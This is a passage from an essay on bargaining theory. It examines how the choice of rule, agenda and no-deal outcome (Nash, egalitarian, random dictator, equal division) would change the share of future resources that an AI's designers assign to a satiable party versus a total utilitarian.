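If they first divide 1 percent of all resources, she gets half of what she needs. In the second bargain she still urgently wants the other half, so the rule gives her that and no more, and the other party gets the rest. If they first divide 2 percent, she gets everything she needs in the first round, and they split the remainder evenly. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore move nearly half of all resources from one party to the other by choosing how much to divide first.

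In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) study negotiations, such as annual labour contracts, in which each agreement is final and becomes the starting point for the next. As the rounds become smaller and more numerous, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules converge on the same outcome. That outcome depends only on how each party ranks the possible results, so the curvature of a party's utility function no longer matters.

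When the parties divide a tiny batch of new galaxies, each values its part almost linearly, so they halve the batch. They halve the next batch too, and so on until they have divided everything. The family-minded person would end up with half of all resources for any e above zero, and so would the parties with logarithmic and square-root utility functions, which get 23 and 33 percent from a single bargain. Modest wants therefore no longer reduce a party's share when the bargaining happens in tiny steps. But the shares also no longer reflect the fact that made the single bargain attractive, which is that one party needs the resources far less than the other.

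In 1977 the economist Ehud Kalai proposed the requirement that settling part of a problem in an earlier round should never change the final agreement. He used it to single out the proportional solutions, which keep the parties' gains in utility in a fixed ratio (Rachmilevitch, 2021, *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*). One of them is the egalitarian solution, under which everyone gains the same amount.

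If the family-minded person's main wants are worth 1 to her and owning everything is worth 1 to the total utilitarian, the egalitarian solution gives her about 0.99 percent of resources, however many rounds there are. But comparing their gains requires a common unit of utility, and the result depends heavily on which unit the designers choose. Suppose they accept his claim that he has much more at stake, and set the value of owning everything at 200 for him. Half a percent of all resources then gives him a gain of about 1, and with e at 0.001 she needs nearly all the rest to match it, so she gets 99.5 percent. Whether arguing for larger stakes helps someone therefore depends on which rule the AI will use.

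### If the talks fail

People's existing wealth is only one of the things that could determine what happens without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the no-deal outcome when a person is torn between moral theories, and find none uniquely compelling. For the standard pair, without any linear want, the choice among no-deal outcomes can halve the satiable party's share.

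| What happens without a deal | Satiable and hungry party's utility | Satiable party's share, Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 0 and 0 | 1% |
| A coin toss for everything, and the winner shuts the other out | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1% |
| The same coin toss, but a satiable winner leaves the rest to her rival | 0.5 and 0.995 | 0.5% |
| Each gets its worst efficient outcome | 0 and 0.99 | 0.5% |
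| Equal division | 1 and 0.5 | Nash product cannot decide |

In the first coin toss, each party has an even chance of getting everything it wants. For shares up to 1 percent, the product of the gains is

(x/0.01 − 0.5) × (0.5 − x)

which is still rising at 1 percent, so she gets everything she needs. Even heavily unequal odds make little difference. She gets her full 1 percent as long as her chance of winning is at least about 2 percent. If it is only 0.5 percent, as in the earlier example of a badly mismatched contest, she gets about 0.25 percent.

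The second coin toss is more realistic for someone who has no use for 99 percent of the universe. If she wins, she takes her 1 percent and lets him have the rest. Without a deal, her expected utility is 0.5 and his is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.995. Giving her a certain 0.5 percent yields the same utilities, and no deal makes both better off. The Nash rule can therefore only replace her even chance of 1 percent with a certain 0.5 percent, which leaves her half satisfied.

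Her generosity halves her share because he no longer has anything to fear from her victory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the general point that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position. Her generosity also makes her share depend much more on her odds of winning. With a 10 percent chance, she gets her full 1 percent if she would shut him out, but only 0.1 percent if she would leave him the rest.

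She can avoid this by being slightly less generous. If she would leave him no more than 97 percent of resources after winning, instead of 99, she gets her full 1 percent. A promise to let 2 percent of the universe go to waste would therefore double what she gets from the bargain, though the designers of a hypothetical bargain presumably want to exclude such threats. She would also get her full share without making any threat if she would leave him everything she didn't need, but the contest itself would destroy at least 1 percent of all resources.

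Both coin tosses are versions of what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the random dictator, where chance decides whose favourite option to follow. They note that this is not well defined if a theory is indifferent between several favourites, and they set the problem aside. It matters for a satiable party because she is indifferent between all shares from 1 to 100 percent. If she also valued extra resources linearly, even very slightly, she would strictly prefer to keep everything. That would remove the ambiguity and raise her share of the bargain from 0.5 percent to 1 percent.

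### Options that nobody would choose

Another candidate for the outcome without a deal gives each party the worst it could get from any available option. Both parties in the standard pair then start from nothing, as in most of the earlier calculations. But under this rule, options that nobody wants can change the bargain.

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has to choose between several grant applications. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The table gives the value of each grant on the two views.

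| Grant | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Abdullah would never approve the migraine research, which is no better than the other applications on either view and much worse on one, but including it can change which of the others he funds. Suppose he gives the two views equal weight. Without the research, the worst outcomes on the two views are 10 and 0, and disease eradication has the largest Nash product, at 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the research lowers the first of those worst outcomes to −50. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication, so he funds the cash transfers.

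Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to consider only efficient options when looking for each view's worst outcome. That fixes Abdullah's problem, but it hurts the family-minded person. Giving her more than 1 percent is never efficient, because she gains nothing from the excess. The total utilitarian's worst efficient outcome is therefore 0.99, and the product becomes

(x/0.01) × (0.01 − x)

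It peaks at 0.5 percent. If the designers ruled out wasteful divisions, they would also limit his possible loss to the 1 percent she needs, and the parties would split that 1 percent evenly.

### Starting from half each

If equal division is the default and the satiable party wants nothing beyond 1 percent, she ends up with only that 1 percent. She gains nothing from any deal she would accept, so the Nash product is always zero and can't rank the deals. As in the sale of surplus shares, efficiency then requires that the rest go to the hungry party. Having little to gain from a deal doesn't help her here, though it usually strengthens a bargainer.

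Any linear want, however weak, reverses this result. If e is above zero, she loses a little by giving up a galaxy, so equal division is already efficient. No deal can make one party better off without hurting the other, and she keeps her half. The parties split resources evenly whether each starts with half of all resources, 1 percent, or any equal share in between.

An AI using one of these defaults would have to know whether her want for more is exactly zero or only very close to it, because she gets 1 percent if e is zero and 50 percent if it is a trillionth. It is hard to imagine how observing her behaviour could reveal the difference, and she would have an obvious reason to report some use for the extra galaxies. Starting from nothing avoids this problem, since the Nash rule then gives her 1 percent in both cases.

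### When nobody knows the default

The AI may also be unsure what would happen without a deal. Suppose there is an even chance that the parties would have nothing and an even chance that each would own 1 percent, and let e again be 0.001. If they wait to bargain until they know which case holds, the family-minded person gets 1 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, or 25.5 percent on average. If they bargain now, the disagreement point is the average of the two cases. Without a deal, she would then expect half of her main wants to go unmet, so the Nash rule gives her only 1 percent. She will therefore want to wait, while the other person will want to settle immediately.

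Few rules avoid conflicts over whether to decide before or after an uncertainty is resolved. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers rules under which nobody can expect to gain by waiting. If such a rule also always picks an efficient outcome and ignores the loss of options it wouldn't have chosen, it must either maximise a sum of utilities or equalise them. The Nash rule meets these two further conditions but neither maximises a sum of utilities nor equalises them, so under it someone can sometimes expect to gain by waiting.

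Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, starts from different requirements, for cases where the parties know their options but not what they would get without a deal. The rules that meet these requirements include both the Nash and egalitarian solutions, so a designer who accepts them still has to choose between two rules that can give the family-minded person 1 percent or 99.5 percent.

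Adding utilities and equalizing gains both require a common unit of utility. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) derives one from the default, using the example of two Roman consuls who have to agree on a policy. If the default is random, a proposed compromise can be scored for each consul by the probability that the default would leave him worse off than the compromise would. These probabilities are on the same scale for both consuls.

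For the division of galaxies, suppose the default gives the family-minded person a random share, with every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and the other person gets the rest. If a deal gives her 1 percent and him 99 percent, the default would leave her worse off than the deal 1 percent of the time and him worse off 99 percent of the time. The deal looks extremely lopsided on this scale, although it gives both of them nearly everything they want, because the scale measures how often each would lose without the deal, not how much. If she had even a slight wish for more, then with an even split, the default would leave each of them worse off 50 percent of the time.

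### Is any starting point neutral?

Before an AI could apply the Nash rule, its designers would have to choose a date for the bargain and decide what the parties already own on that date, whether the parties will settle everything at once, and what a satisfied winner would do with resources she doesn't need. Each of these choices can change the satiable party's share, in some cases from 1 percent to 50 percent, even if what she wants stays the same.

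Two of the defaults have a good claim to be neutral. If neither party gets anything, they are equal in both resources and satisfaction. A coin toss that leaves the loser with nothing also makes them equal on average. Both defaults lead to a division of 1 and 99 percent. But the coin toss treats the parties equally only if the family-minded person, on winning, would keep 99 percent of the universe from someone who wants it, for no benefit to herself. If the designers assume, more accurately, that she wouldn't do this, her share of the deal is halved.

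Starting from nothing doesn't require any such assumption about her, but it does assume that nobody has a claim to any of the galaxies before the deal, which an advocate of equal shares denies. Starting with half each also gives them equal resources, and it lets her keep 49 percent that she would otherwise lose, provided she has any use for it.
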